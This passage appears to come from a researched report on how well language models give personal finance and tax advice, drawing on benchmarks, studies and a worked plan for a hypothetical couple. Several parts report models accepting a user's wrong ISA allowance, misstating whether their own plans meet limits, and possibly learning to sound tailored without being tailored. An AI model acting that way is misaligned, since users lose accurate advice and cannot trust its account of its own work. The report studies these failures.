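Ross and Lo tested only OpenAI's models so that differences between companies' training methods would not affect the comparison. Their result could therefore be specific to OpenAI, though other researchers have found similar behaviour in other companies' models.

In *Using GPT-4 for Financial Advice*, Fieberg, Hornuf and Streich (2023) found that GPT-4's portfolios reflected risk tolerance and risk capacity but responded little to how long the client would invest. In *Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice*, Fieberg, Hornuf and colleagues (2025) tested 32 models on 64 investor profiles. Ross and Lo report that the team found the same reliance on stated risk tolerance and considered it broadly appropriate.

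Agliata and Hasso (2026), in *Generative AI as an Investment Advisor*, asked GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 to choose one of three portfolios, with 30%, 60% or 90% in shares, for each of 1,000 invented clients. They fitted a statistical model to each chatbot's choices, then removed one trait at a time and measured how much worse the fit became. Larger numbers mean that the trait mattered more:

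| Trait removed | GPT 5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk tolerance | 7,144 | 6,831 | 4,987 |
| Time horizon | 5,493 | 4,594 | 4,533 |
| Goal | 186 | 172 | 186 |
| Income | 154 | 128 | 88 |
| Age | 80 | 43 | 287 |

So these models relied mainly on two facts, including the time horizon, which GPT-4 had largely neglected. That looks like progress, although the set-ups differed too much for a direct comparison. The lesser traits still mattered when the first two didn't clearly favor one portfolio. For a single 45-year-old with moderate risk tolerance, a high income and a 30-year horizon, the estimated chance that Gemini would choose the riskiest portfolio was 37%. It fell to 20% if the client was married with dependents.

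Agliata and Hasso find the pattern mostly reassuring because, according to investment theory, an adviser should look at risk tolerance and time horizon. But their profiles included no debts, cash reserves or taxes, so the models could not weigh them. The menu also had no portfolio safe enough for the couple's $90,000 deposit. Even the most cautious one had a worst past loss of 16%, which would be $14,400 of their money.

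Human advisers give less weight to a stated attitude to risk than language models do. In *Do Financial Advisors Have Different Beliefs than Lay People?*, Rumpf, Haliassos and colleagues (2024) asked professionals and lay people how much various invented investors should put into risky assets. Both groups responded to the investors' traits broadly as portfolio theory suggests, and the professionals did so more. The same team (Bakshi and colleagues, 2026) later compared a language model with human advisers in *From Humans to Algorithms* and found that the model responded to declared risk tolerance about three times as strongly as the humans did. This doesn't establish who was right, because the humans may have responded too little.

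### How much weight risk tolerance deserves

Fieberg and colleagues have some theory on their side. In a classic textbook model, which the economist Robert Merton published in 1969, the best share to hold in stocks is:

share in stocks = (return on stocks − return on cash) / (risk aversion × variance of stock returns)

Risk aversion is the only term that describes the client, since the others describe the market. Suppose stocks return 4 percentage points more than cash and their volatility is 16%, which makes the variance 0.0256. A client with a risk aversion of 2 should hold 0.04 / (2 × 0.0256), or 78%, in stocks, and a client with a risk aversion of 4 should hold 39%. An adviser who followed this formula would have a feature concentration of 1 and would be right if the model's assumptions held.

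One of those assumptions is that the client has no fixed bill due on a fixed date. If the hypothetical couple put 78% of their $1,060,000 into shares, they would have about $233,000 left elsewhere. They need $265,000 for spending, the deposit and the reserve by the end of 2028, so more than $30,000 of that money would be in shares. A sensible adviser could use the risk answer to decide how to invest what they don't need soon, and use the deadline instead for the rest.

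Feature concentration can't always distinguish a sensible adviser from a collapsed one. An adviser might recommend 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% in shares according to the client's risk answer, but no shares to anyone who needs the money soon. If the four answers are equally common and 5 clients in 100 need their money soon, the risk answer still accounts for 76% to 80% of the variation in the advice, depending on how one credits the part that the two facts explain only together. That is well within the range that Ross and Lo describe as collapse, even though this adviser handles every deadline correctly.

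The sample, however, strengthens the evidence against GPT-4o. Clients were spread evenly across four timeline bands, so about a quarter were in the shortest, one to five years. With that many short timelines, the risk answer would account for only 33% to 44% of the variation in the careful adviser's recommendations. It accounted for 88% of the variation in GPT-4o's, which is hard to reconcile with keeping money out of shares when a client needs it soon. GPT-5.4's 55% is easier to defend. A client with five years to go can reasonably hold some shares, and under a milder rule about deadlines the risk answer would account for more of the variation.

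### Using a fact is not the same as using it correctly

A test like Ross and Lo's checks only which facts affect a model's answers. It can show that a model ignores the client's timeline, but not that a model which does respond to the timeline changes its answers in the right direction.

In Agliata and Hasso's tests, GPT 5.5 and Gemini recommended less risk when the goal was a child's education instead of retirement, with the same horizon and everything else equal. Claude recommended more, and its odds of choosing a riskier portfolio nearly tripled. All three took account of the goal, which a measure of concentration would count in their favor, but a parent would get opposite advice depending on which chatbot they asked.

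A more demanding test would change facts whose effect nobody disputes. Evaluators could say the couple needs their deposit in 18 years instead of 18 months, and check that the model stops ruling out shares for it. They wouldn't have to agree on the rest of the portfolio. They could do the same with the couple's insurance, because moving them from the marketplace to a former employer's plan removes the income ceiling. None of the studies above tested this kind of change.

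### Human advisers have habits too

Professional advisers don't weigh everything either. Bakshi and colleagues cite a 2017 study of retail advice by Foerster, Linnainmaa and others, which found that advisers often give similar portfolios to clients with different profiles. In *Financial advice behavior*, Baeckström and Matkovskyy (2025) compared professionals with language models on invented clients and found that the professionals projected their own portfolios onto the clients. Rumpf and colleagues found that recommendations varied with the professional's own income and risk aversion.

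This is a good reply to the claim that chatbots personalise less than humans do, but it is a poor defence of their advice. A client with a deposit due in 18 months loses the same amount whether a human adviser or a chatbot overlooked the deposit. Human advisers' habits also differ, whereas millions of households consult the same few models, so an oversight in a popular model will give a great many people the same bad advice at once. *One Advisor for the Whole World?*, a working paper from the SAFE research institute in Frankfurt, put the same portfolio problem to leading models for 21 countries, each in its own language. The advice was nearly uniform across countries, although the explanations referred to local circumstances. It depended far more on which model the household asked.

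Comparing averages can hide all this. Most of the models in Baeckström and Matkovskyy's study recommended safer portfolios than the professionals did, which could cost investors up to £42,000 for every £100,000 invested over 20 years, according to King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026). But a model could match the professionals' average while giving every client the same portfolio. The researchers therefore recommend testing each model separately, client by client.

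### Why models might lean on so few facts

The experiments establish how the models behave, but the explanations for that behaviour are still largely conjecture.

Ross and Lo suggest that the cause may be shortcut learning, in which a network picks up a rule that works on most of its training examples but isn't the one its developers wanted. The standard example is an image classifier that recognises cows by the grass around them. In writing about investment, the word "aggressive" and a large holding of shares appear together so often that a model could predict one from the other without weighing income against debt. This explanation fits the results, but Ross and Lo didn't examine the training data or the inside of the models, so they can't tell whether it is correct.

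Another possible cause is the training text, which is full of rules of thumb such as holding fewer shares with age or saving a round percentage of income. *One Advisor for the Whole World?* comes closest to providing evidence for this. It found that models' answers followed popular financial advice where that differs from academic finance, and didn't account for the household's assets and debts even when the prompt stated them. Agliata and Hasso suspect that writing about retirement emphasizes protecting one's savings, which could explain why Claude's advice became much more cautious for 62-year-olds. They add that their experiment can't separate this from other causes. For example, the people who rate answers during training may object more to a risky portfolio for an older client than to an overly cautious one for a younger client. The popular rules aren't necessarily bad, since Choukhmane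 and colleagues found that chatbots' advice broadly agrees with economists' life cycle models, which describe how a household should save and invest from working age to death.

Training may also reward answers for sounding tailored. Someone who rates a single answer can see whether it mentions the house deposit, but not whether the recommendation would have been different without one. A model trained on such ratings could learn to mention facts without using them. The evidence for this is indirect. *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* reports a user study in which people often trusted an adviser with an extroverted manner more, even when its advice was worse. In Ross and Lo's experiment, when search made GPT-5.4's portfolios more alike, the judges still rated its explanations as at least as well fitted to the client in 97% of comparisons. Advice can evidently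 sound tailored without being tailored, but neither result shows that training on ratings is the cause. A developer could test this by training two copies of one model, rewarding the first for highly rated answers and the second for changing its recommendation when a decisive fact changes.

### Newer models and targeted training

The newest models in these studies still respond very strongly to the client's answer about risk. In October 2026, Bakshi and colleagues described each of 100 real households to seven models eleven times, changing only the client's willingness to take risk, on a scale from 0 to 10. Going from 0 to 10 raised the recommended share in stocks by 48 to 72 percentage points, depending on the model. At 0, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash recommended no stocks to any household, regardless of age or wealth. At 10, the models' recommendations varied with age, averaging 85%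 in stocks for clients under 40 and 55% for those aged 60 and over.

These figures measure how far one answer moves the advice, not feature concentration, so they can't show whether the improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4 has continued. They do show that newer models still rely heavily on a single answer, which matters more because people answer the question inconsistently.

A prompt that discourages a model from trusting that answer doesn't necessarily make it use the rest of the profile either. When Bakshi and colleagues added their warning about the answer's reliability, Mistral Large 4 mostly replaced one simple rule with another, based on age. The typical difference in its advice due to age doubled from 8 points to 16, while the difference due to the household's financial assets rose only from 3.0 to 3.3.

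Training a model specifically for household finance might work better, but the evidence so far doesn't address this. Theerthala (2025), in *Synthesizing Behaviorally-Grounded Reasoning Chains*, took 19,000 money questions from Reddit, had other models write reasoning and answers for them, and trained a small open model, Qwen-3-8B, on the result. The trained model scored about as well as models two to four times its size. However, the main test measured how closely its answers resembled reference answers produced the same way as the training data, and a panel of language models judged the rest. A model could do well on both while basing its advice on one fact.

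The training material could make the problem worse. Theerthala's process drew on popular guides such as Investopedia and the Bogleheads investing community, which teach sound general rules and so might strengthen the habits that need correcting. Paired training examples might teach more. One version of the couple would have a deposit due in 18 months and the other would not, and the model would receive a reward only if the two plans differed where the deposit should change the advice.

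## Applying tax and benefit rules exactly

An adviser who weighs every fact about a client can still get a tax question wrong by using last year's figure or another country's rule. Even a small error can be costly. The hypothetical couple, for example, lose their whole insurance credit if their income is one dollar over $86,560.

### How one wrong figure spreads

A single line of an American tax return can depend on the year, the household's filing status and its income. One example is the cap on the deduction for state and local taxes. *Law And Order* (Han, Takashima and colleagues, 2026) turned this cap into computer code, along with the rest of the return. For 2025 the cap is $40,000, or $20,000 for a married person who files separately. For couples who file together, the cap falls by 30 cents for every dollar of income above $500,000, but never below $10,000. A couple with an income of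 $550,000 can deduct up to $40,000 − 0.30 × $50,000, or $25,000. This amount goes into their total deductions, which reduce the taxable income used to calculate their tax.

The 26 tax forms in Han and colleagues' study have 1,847 entries. The taxpayer supplies 1,021 of them and calculates the other 826 from earlier entries, in chains of up to 30 steps. Someone who got each step right 99% of the time would finish a 30-step chain correctly 74% of the time. When they sorted GPT-5.5's answers by chain length, most of the errors were in the longer chains.

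The effect of a mistake depends on where in the calculation it happens. Suppose the couple withdraw the same amount from their retirement accounts each year, and a chatbot uses the 2026 standard deduction instead of the 2027 one. The 2026 deduction is $1,000 smaller, so the chatbot overstates their tax by $120.

Confusing household income with taxable income costs far more. If the couple sell $205,000 of their funds in 2027, their household income is $96,750, which is $10,190 over the ceiling for the insurance credit, and they lose the whole credit. A chatbot that subtracts the $33,200 standard deduction before checking the ceiling gets $63,550 and tells them they have $23,010 to spare. Its arithmetic is correct, but the ceiling applies to income before that deduction.

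### Tests on complete tax returns

Tax returns are a good test of this skill because every line has a right answer. In July 2025, the tax software company Column Tax published an early test of this kind, *TaxCalcBench* (2025), with 51 cases that each include all the information the return requires. The best models of the time got fewer than a third of the federal returns right. They used the wrong tax tables, made arithmetic errors and misjudged eligibility. Allowing errors of up to $5 in the final tax or refund raised the share of returns counted as correct by 15 to 20 percentage points.

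In October 2026, Han and colleagues tested much newer models on returns from this benchmark, using the rules for tax year 2025. Each model first worked out the returns directly, with and without web search. Then it wrote a program to do the calculation, and the researchers ran the program on the same kind of data.

| Model | Directly | With web search | Its own program, first draft | Its own program, after repairs |
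|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 38% | 66% | 95% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 40% | 64% | 52.5% | 95% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40% | 48% | 55% | 92.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 6% | – | 62.5% | 95% |

Each figure is the percentage of returns with every checked entry correct, and the last column gives the result for the better of two repair methods. The columns are only roughly comparable because they may not cover the same returns. The paper describes a test set of 51, but the percentages for direct answers are consistent with a total of 50 and those for programs with a total of 40. This mismatch is too small to explain the difference between 38% and 100%.

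Even without search, GPT-6 got 83% of individual entries right. It scored low on whole returns because a return counts as correct only if every entry is right. In an experiment on 2024 returns, GPT-5.5 wrote a program that filled in 91% of entries correctly but got only 35% of whole returns right, mainly because its refund formula was wrong. That error affected every return that ended in a refund, but no others.

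Real filers also have to find out what information is missing. *TaxLab*, from Columbia University's DAPLab research group, includes this step. It gives a model an empty tax workbook, a collection of official guidance and part of a taxpayer's information. A simulated taxpayer has the rest and answers only the specific question the model asks. The 55 cases cover 63 tax issues, and an accountant reviewed all of them along with the 3,142 rules that generate the correct returns.

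Claude Opus 5.5 got every key field right on 64% of returns, the highest share of any model. Claude Fable 5.1 did best on individual key fields (91.9% right) and on the final outcome of the return (81.8% right). Because Fable got every key field right on at most 64% of returns, at least about 18% of its returns reached the correct outcome despite a mistake in a key field. Such mistakes can still matter to a household that is planning ahead. For example, the couple could owe no income tax under two withdrawal plans but qualify for the insurance credit under only one.

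The strongest models' errors clustered in a few areas. For example, Opus 5.5's error rate on the deduction for medical and dental costs was 5.2 times its average. This helps developers because extra checks are easier to write for one deduction than for the whole tax code.

Models find isolated tax questions easier than complete returns. On Vals AI's *TaxEval*, a set of such questions, the top model had reached 80% by September 2026, and Vals AI retired the test because it considered the scores saturated. The tests on returns used different models and questions, so the size of the gap between the scores means little. But a model that can explain each rule may still fail to apply 30 of them in the right order.

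### British money questions

Most people who ask a chatbot about money want an explanation or a recommendation, not a completed form. Saturn's *Artificial Authority* (2026) tested such answers in Britain with 121 questions on subjects including pensions, tax, debt and savings. Saturn asked 18 models each question five times. The 17 models included in the averages, which leave out one retired model, passed 43% of the time, according to Randall (2026), in *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds*.

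| Models | Questions | Answers that passed |
|---|---|---|
| All 17 | All | 43% |
| All 17 | Easy: general knowledge, no calculation | 54% |
| All 17 | Hard: interacting tax rules and precise figures | 12% |
| Paid | All | 51% |
| Free | All | 37% |
| Free | Hard | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 (reasoning), the best model | All | 61% |
| Claude Opus 5 (reasoning) | Hard | 33% |

Most of the failures that Randall describes were omissions. Missing a required figure, limit or deadline accounted for 18.4% of errors, and being incomplete in some other way accounted for another 37.1%. Invented rules made up 6.1% and outdated rules 2.3%. If each failed answer counts once, a chatbot invented a rule in about 3 or 4 of every 100 answers. That is much less alarming than a failure rate of 57%, but still high for anyone relying on the answer.

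Actuarial Post's *AI models give inaccurate financial advice 57% of the time* describes a mistake about pension tax rules by Claude Haiku 4.5, a free model, that could have led to a £17,500 charge. A Claude model also wrongly told a graduate that student loan repayments could stop on moving abroad. Models advised people who asked for help with debt to pay off the debts with the highest interest rate first, which is good advice for someone with several credit cards but can get a tenant evicted if the rent goes unpaid.

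Saturn has a commercial interest in these results, because a study that makes general-purpose chatbots look unreliable helps its business. It sells AI to more than 750 financial advice firms and planned to launch a new product for them in the same month as the study, according to Baxter's *Saturn targets £800 advice journey with AI operating system*. Saturn's tests also predate the stronger models Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6, which could score considerably higher on the same questions.

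### How all-pass grading lowers a score

Strict grading explains much of why models that can solve hard mathematics problems passed only 54% of easy questions. Saturn used all-pass grading, which counts an answer as right only if it includes every required figure, rule, warning and deadline.

If an answer needs n independent elements and a model gets each one right with probability p, the chance that it passes is:

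pass rate = pⁿ

A model that gets each of ten elements right 92% of the time passes 0.92¹⁰, or 43%, of the time. At 81% per element, it passes 12% of the time. These match Saturn's overall score and its score on hard questions.

| Accuracy on each element | 5 elements | 10 elements | 25 elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 78% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 28% |
| 92% | 66% | 43% | 12% |
| 81% | 35% | 12% | 1% |

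Ten elements is only an illustration. As the right-hand column shows, a model that is right 92% of the time on each element also passes just 12% of the time if the answer needs 25 of them. So we can't tell from the pass rates alone whether the steep fall on hard questions means that models know the interacting rules less well or merely that the markers required more of each answer.

Errors on different elements also aren't independent. A model that misreads a question as being about another kind of pension will get several elements wrong together. When errors cluster, more answers have none, so a given pass rate implies a lower accuracy on each element than the formula suggests. On the tax returns, GPT-6 got 83% of entries right. If its errors had been independent, it would have completed about 16% of returns with only ten entries, and a smaller share of longer ones, but it completed 38%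 of returns. Some of this clustering probably comes from wrong figures carried forward, and some from certain returns being easier.

All-pass grading makes sense when the constraints interact. If a plan for the couple handles nine limits correctly but misses the income ceiling, they still lose $21,154. All-pass grading also treats every omission alike, however. An answer that doesn't suggest talking to a professional fails in the same way as one that misses a £17,500 charge, though a household would care much more about the charge. Saturn's 57% is therefore not the share of answers that would lose someone money.

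For the launch of Finances in ChatGPT, OpenAI had more than 50 finance professionals help develop and grade a set of difficult personal finance tasks. It combined their quality ratings with a measure of accuracy into a weighted score out of 100. GPT-5.5 Thinking, then the default model for Finances, scored 79, and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 82.5.

ChatGPT's composite score of 79 could come from partly correct answers to every question or from fully correct answers to most of them, and the difference matters a great deal to the user. The score therefore doesn't establish that ChatGPT gets 79% of questions right, or that it does nearly twice as well as the models in Saturn's study. A model that gets eight out of ten elements right in every answer might score 80 with a grader who gives partial credit, but it would score 0 with one who requires every element to be right. A model that answers four questions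 in five perfectly and gets nothing right in the fifth would score 80 with both graders.

The questions were different too, and OpenAI's announcement doesn't include the tasks or the weights. OpenAI's commercial interest is also the opposite of Saturn's, since it wants people to use the product it was testing. The composite is more useful for comparing successive OpenAI models, which is how the company presents it, than for judging whether a particular answer is safe to act on.

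### Wrong allowances and foreign rules

Sometimes the user supplies the wrong figure. In September 2025 Which?, a British consumer organisation, asked six AI tools how to invest a £25,000 annual allowance for an ISA, a British account whose returns are free of tax. The real allowance was £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot did not correct the figure, and their advice could have led someone to pay in more than the rules permit.

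This was one question out of 40, and the companies have since replaced those models. But it isolates a weakness that learning the rules may not fix, since a model may have learned the correct allowance and still answer as if the user's mistaken premise were true. The couple could make a similar mistake. If they had read an article from 2024, they might ask, "There's no income limit on the insurance credit any more, so how much should we take from our retirement accounts?" An assistant that accepts this premise won't check the income limit.

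Overall scores don't show errors like this. Experts at Which? rated every answer for accuracy, relevance, clarity, usefulness and ethical responsibility. Across all subjects, Copilot scored 68% and ChatGPT 64%. Someone who hadn't seen the answer about ISAs would think both were middling but usable.

Users also forget to say where they live. Josh Wilson tested five tools on 15 common money questions for Which? magazine's publisher. He told Rowe, in *Can AI replace financial advice?*, that answers were often about the United States unless the question mentioned the UK. When asked about travel insurance for people with existing medical conditions, ChatGPT and Gemini said that insurers look back 60 to 180 days. British insurers generally want to know about at least the past two to five years, so a traveller who followed the answer could fail to declare a condition and find the policy worthless.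 Most of the tools did request income and savings when Wilson asked how much a person could borrow for a house. Models seem more likely to request a missing fact when the question makes the gap obvious.

According to Which?, Google objected that the test appeared to rest on just 15 queries. That is a fair criticism of any ranking based on the test. Wilson's reply, in effect, is that the test didn't need to establish how common the errors are, because even if only one user in 20 receives such an answer, a very large number of people are affected.

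A tax answer should depend on marital status and residence because the law does, but it should not depend on race. Peat (2026), in *Should a chatbot manage your bank account?*, describes a University of Georgia study that gave seven chatbots three invented cases, varying only the person's race and gender. ChatGPT, Copilot and DeepSeek recommended larger emergency savings for women and for African Americans. Meta AI suggested safer portfolios for women. Claude recommended $37,500 in emergency savings every time, about $10,000 more than the other tools on average.

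Swarn Chatterjee, one of the researchers, suggested to Peat that a model's answers might reflect an assumption that some groups take longer to find a new job. A longer search could be a reason to save more, but the user hadn't asked for advice based on a group average. The study doesn't show that any of these amounts was wrong, because no official figure exists for emergency savings. Chatbots also give different answers to the same prompt, so small differences between groups may be due to chance.

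The seven tools agreed completely on one point, that a retired 67-year-old should withdraw 4% of savings a year. This is a well-known rule of thumb, so their agreement shows only that they have all learned it. For the hypothetical couple, 4% of $1,060,000 is $42,400, well short of the $70,000 they spend. The rule also doesn't specify which account they should withdraw from, and that choice determines their tax and insurance credit.

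### Where search, code and tax software help

Search helps most with figures that change every year. It raised GPT-6's score on complete returns from 38% to 66%, presumably by supplying the current tables and limits, but Fable 5.1's only from 40% to 48%. In DAPLab's test, access to official tax documents added 7.3 percentage points to the share of returns on which GPT-6 Astra got every key field right.

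A model that searches also has to recognise which pages are current and trustworthy. Which?'s *Can AI really find you the best savings deal?* found that ChatGPT relied on websites whose rates could be out of date, and that both the answer and its sources changed when the writer asked again. In Wilson's test, ChatGPT linked to a Reddit thread when asked about council tax, and Google's AI Overviews linked to an Instagram video when asked how many ISAs a person can invest in. For the couple, a model might accurately quote and cite an article from the years when the insurance credit had no income ceiling, and they would still lose the credit.

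Code removes arithmetic errors. If the model writes the tax rules as a program once and reuses it, a developer can also find a mistake and fix it for everyone, whereas an ordinary chatbot has to reconstruct the rules in every conversation. Han and colleagues' system corrects its program line by line. It runs the program on returns that people have already completed, finds the first entries that disagree and has the model rewrite only the formulas behind them. For GPT-5.5, this raised the share of correct 2025 returns from 17.5% to 95%, whereas letting the model revise the whole program raised it only to 37.5%. The Claude models did better when they revised the whole program.

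Repair can make a program worse. On the 2024 returns, GPT-6's first draft had a perfect score, but general debugging reduced it to 86%. The method also needs someone to supply correct returns for comparison. And a program that passes every test can still be wrong for unusual households. The 2025 test returns covered 93% of the entries but only 73% of the branches, the points where the rules treat taxpayers differently, so a mistake in an untested branch would not have shown up.

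To look for hidden mistakes of this sort, the researchers took 50 formulas written by Opus 5.5 and tried to prove each one equivalent to its counterpart in the reference program. They succeeded for 43. Of the other seven, six contained an error by Opus, and in the seventh the reference program was wrong. It gave certain widowed taxpayers a figure of $400,000 where the official instructions specify $200,000.

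Commercial tax software benefits from years of expensive maintenance by specialists. Han and colleagues report that the American government's own filing system, Direct File, took more than two years and $16 million to build. A chatbot can send its figures to commercial software instead of recreating it. In May 2026, OpenAI announced plans to let ChatGPT users get tax estimates from Intuit, the company behind TurboTax, for questions such as the effect of selling shares.

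An exact estimate can still be too narrow. If the couple asked about the income tax on selling $205,000 of their funds in 2027, the correct answer would be $0. The estimate would include the lost insurance credit only if the software covered the credit and someone had entered their marketplace plan. The software would also need the correct purchase price for the funds, since an estimate based on a wrong price would look just as precise.

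Tax-return software is also limited by timing, because people mostly use it after the year has ended, when the couple can no longer undo the sale. A planning calculator can run the same rules in advance, and with complete inputs it would show that this sale would make them lose the credit. But it only evaluates the plans they enter, so they would have to think of another combination of withdrawals and try again.

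## Finding one plan that meets every limit

The couple could raise their $205,000 through many combinations of fund sales and retirement withdrawals, but the three common rules they might try first each break a limit. The usual tool for such a problem is a solver, a program that searches for the best choice within limits written as equations and inequalities. This one is small enough to write that way and solve by hand.

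### The couple's problem in equations

The couple choose how much of their fund to sell in 2027 and 2028 (S₁ and S₂) and how much to withdraw from their retirement savings in the same years (W₁ and W₂). T₁ and T₂ are the income tax they owe. For now, we assume that share prices stay the same.

Over the two years they need $205,000, which already includes the $35,000 reserve, plus any tax:

S₁ + S₂ + W₁ + W₂ = 205,000 + T₁ + T₂

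The $90,000 deposit should be in cash by the end of 2027. They start that year with $60,000 and spend $70,000, so they have to raise at least $100,000 after tax in the first year:

S₁ + W₁ − T₁ ≥ 100,000

Their income, which includes 45% of fund sales and all retirement withdrawals, must stay between the floor and the ceiling for the insurance credit in both years. Dividends add $4,500 in 2027 and then shrink with the holding, by 1.5 cents for each dollar of funds sold:

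29,863 ≤ 4,500 + 0.45 S₁ + W₁ ≤ 86,560

29,863 ≤ 4,500 − 0.015 S₁ + 0.45 S₂ + W₂ ≤ 86,560

(These use the higher of the two floors, which applies in states with expanded Medicaid, and the 2027 figures for both years.)

As long as the couple stay under the income ceiling, they owe tax only on retirement withdrawals above $33,200 a year. Even at the ceiling, their income after the standard deduction would be $53,360, far below the $102,100 at which long-term gains become taxable.

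If they make no retirement withdrawals, they owe no tax, S₂ is 205,000 − S₁, and each limit becomes a limit on the first sale. The deposit requires a first sale of at least $100,000. The 2027 ceiling limits it to $182,355. The 2028 floor limits it further, to $143,843, because a large first sale leaves little to sell in the second year. The other two limits are looser, so any first sale between $100,000 and about $143,800 works.

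The simplest choice in that range is to sell $102,500 of funds each year. The couple's income is about $50,600 in 2027 and $49,100 in 2028, so they keep the credit in both years. They end 2027 with $92,500 in cash, pay the deposit in 2028 and finish that year with exactly $35,000.

### If shares fall before the second sale

This plan keeps the second year's money in shares for about a year. If shares fall 30% before the second sale, the remaining funds drop from $197,500 to $138,250, which still covers the $102,500. But the couple paid $108,625 for those funds, so the gain on the sale shrinks to about $22,000 and their income falls below the floor.

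| | 2027 | 2028, prices unchanged | 2028, after a 30% fall | 2028, after the fall, with a repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funds before the sale | $300,000 | $197,500 | $138,250 | $138,250 |
| Fund sale | $102,500 | $102,500 | $102,500 | $90,500 |
| Retirement withdrawal | $0 | $0 | $0 | $12,000 |
| Gain on the sale | $46,125 | $46,125 | $21,964 | $19,393 |
| Dividends | $4,500 | $2,963 | $2,963 | $2,963 |
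| Household income | $50,625 | $49,088 | $24,927 | $34,356 |
| Income tax | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

An income of $24,927 still qualifies the couple for the credit in a state without expanded Medicaid, where the minimum is $21,640. In states with expanded Medicaid, it is $4,936 too low. The couple can raise their income enough by withdrawing $12,000 from the retirement accounts and selling $12,000 less of the funds. A withdrawal of about $6,300 would be just enough, but $12,000 leaves room for a dividend cut or a higher minimum in 2028. The standard deduction covers the whole withdrawal, so they still owe no tax.

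The couple will need the repair only if shares fall by more than about 25%, and they can wait to decide on it until late 2028, when they will know most of that year's income. A solver can also allow for this by looking for a first sale that works at today's prices and leaves a workable second step if shares fall.

A loss in the share market calls for more income, which may seem odd. Someone who thinks only about tax, or only about the ceiling, would be pleased that the gain had shrunk.

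### Why fluent text is not a search

When all the limits are straight-line relationships like these, the acceptable plans form a shape with flat sides. If a best plan exists, there is one at a corner of that shape. A common method moves from corner to corner until no neighbouring corner is better, which proves that no other acceptable plan is better either. The solver can also detect when no plan satisfies every limit.

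A language model that answers immediately skips this process. If its first sentence recommends equal withdrawals from the retirement accounts, the rest of the answer will probably develop that plan, explaining that the tax is modest, that no early-withdrawal penalty applies at 62, and that most of the savings remain untouched. All three points are correct, but the plan still puts the couple $20,440 over the ceiling in the first year.

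A reader can at least find an arithmetic mistake on the page, but nothing in this answer would alert them to the missing ceiling, because it looks just like an answer for a couple who have no ceiling.

Models also break limits that are explicitly stated. *ConstraintBench* (Tso, Schmittou and colleagues, 2026) gave six models 200 business planning problems, stating every limit and allowing no solver. A program then checked each answer against each limit. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met every limit in 65% of the problems. The models did much better on plan quality, since the plans that met every limit achieved on average 89% to 96% of the best possible result, depending on the model.

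In the portfolio problems, the models met every limit 67% of the time on average. They tended to favour plans with the highest return and miss secondary requirements, such as keeping at least a quarter of the money in defensive assets. An adviser would make a similar mistake by minimising the couple's tax but forgetting their insurance.

Success also varied with how the limits interacted. It averaged 83% in problems about what a factory should produce, where the limits were fairly independent, but under 1% in problems about assigning workers to tasks, where each limit was easy to meet alone and all of them were hard to meet together. Tso and colleagues think the models also misread how the assignment problems worked, so interaction probably isn't the whole explanation. Still, *Can Large Language Models Reason and Optimize Under Constraints?* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that models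 remain fragile when limits interact strongly. In *DeepPlanning*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that even leading models struggled with travel and shopping plans that had to satisfy limits on the whole plan, such as a total budget.

A model's statement that its plan works is weak evidence that it does. In the business problems, each model gave the wrong cost, profit or other result for its own plan in 20 to 34 of the 200 cases, sometimes with errors of more than 100%. If a chatbot states that a plan "keeps your income under the limit", the couple should add up the income themselves.

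### What happens as limits accumulate

*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) measured how success falls as the number of rules grows. Fifteen models wrote short texts under one to twelve rules at once, such as using exactly three paragraphs or avoiding a certain letter, and programs checked every rule. With eight rules, the models followed each one about 41% of the time but all eight only 5.7% of the time.

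Those averages combine results from very different models. If every model had a 41% chance of satisfying each rule and the failures were independent, they would satisfy all eight rules less than 0.1% of the time, so stronger models and easier rules must account for most of the successes. GPT-5.5, the strongest model, satisfied every rule more than half the time until there were seven rules. Twelve of the fifteen models fell below half with three rules or fewer.

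Failures on different rules were nearly independent, except when the rules depended on the same feature of the text, such as the number of sentences. Vasileva concludes that the rules mostly don't interfere with one another. Each adds another chance to fail, as each required element does in all-pass grading. A household's limits, however, can interfere with one another, because a larger retirement withdrawal uses up room under the income ceiling. They are also easier for a model to check in writing than the word count of a sentence it is still composing. The rate of decline may therefore be quite different for financial plans, and nobody seems to have measured it.

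The experiment also tested some simple fixes. Telling models to plan before writing had no consistent effect. Asking them to check and revise their answer, or giving them five attempts, let them handle at most one or two more rules. Five attempts helped less than half as much as they would have if they had been independent, because the models tended to fail on the same tasks each time. A user who asks for a new plan may therefore get one that is worded differently but breaks the same limit.

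### How far reasoning models have closed the gap

When a reasoning model drops a failed plan and tries another, it is doing a kind of search, but nothing guarantees that the search will find a plan that meets every limit, even if one exists.

In *Constructing a Portfolio Optimization Benchmark Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, Cho and Kim (2026) asked GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B to pick the best of four portfolios. When the aim was the highest return relative to risk, each model was right less than 10% of the time. Random guessing would have been right 25% of the time, so the models were probably following a wrong rule, such as choosing the portfolio with the highest return. Results from these older models are weak evidence about current ones.

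More room to reason can help, but it isn't enough on its own. In the test with writing rules, Claude 4.7 Opus rose from tenth place to second when it was allowed four times as much output. Most of the models in the business problems had about 55,000 tokens for reasoning, yet the best of them still broke a limit in 35% of the problems. Some used all their tokens without giving an answer.

Stronger models have appeared since both tests. The couple also has only four amounts to choose and a handful of limits to meet, so their problem is far smaller than most of those business problems. A current reasoning model given every limit would very probably find an acceptable plan. It might still fail on a version that covered 30 years, several tax rules and a range of market outcomes.

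### Letting a solver do the search

A model can also translate the user's description into equations, have a solver search for a plan, and explain the result. Tso and colleagues say this is more reliable for most practical uses than having the model answer directly, though they did not allow it in their own test.

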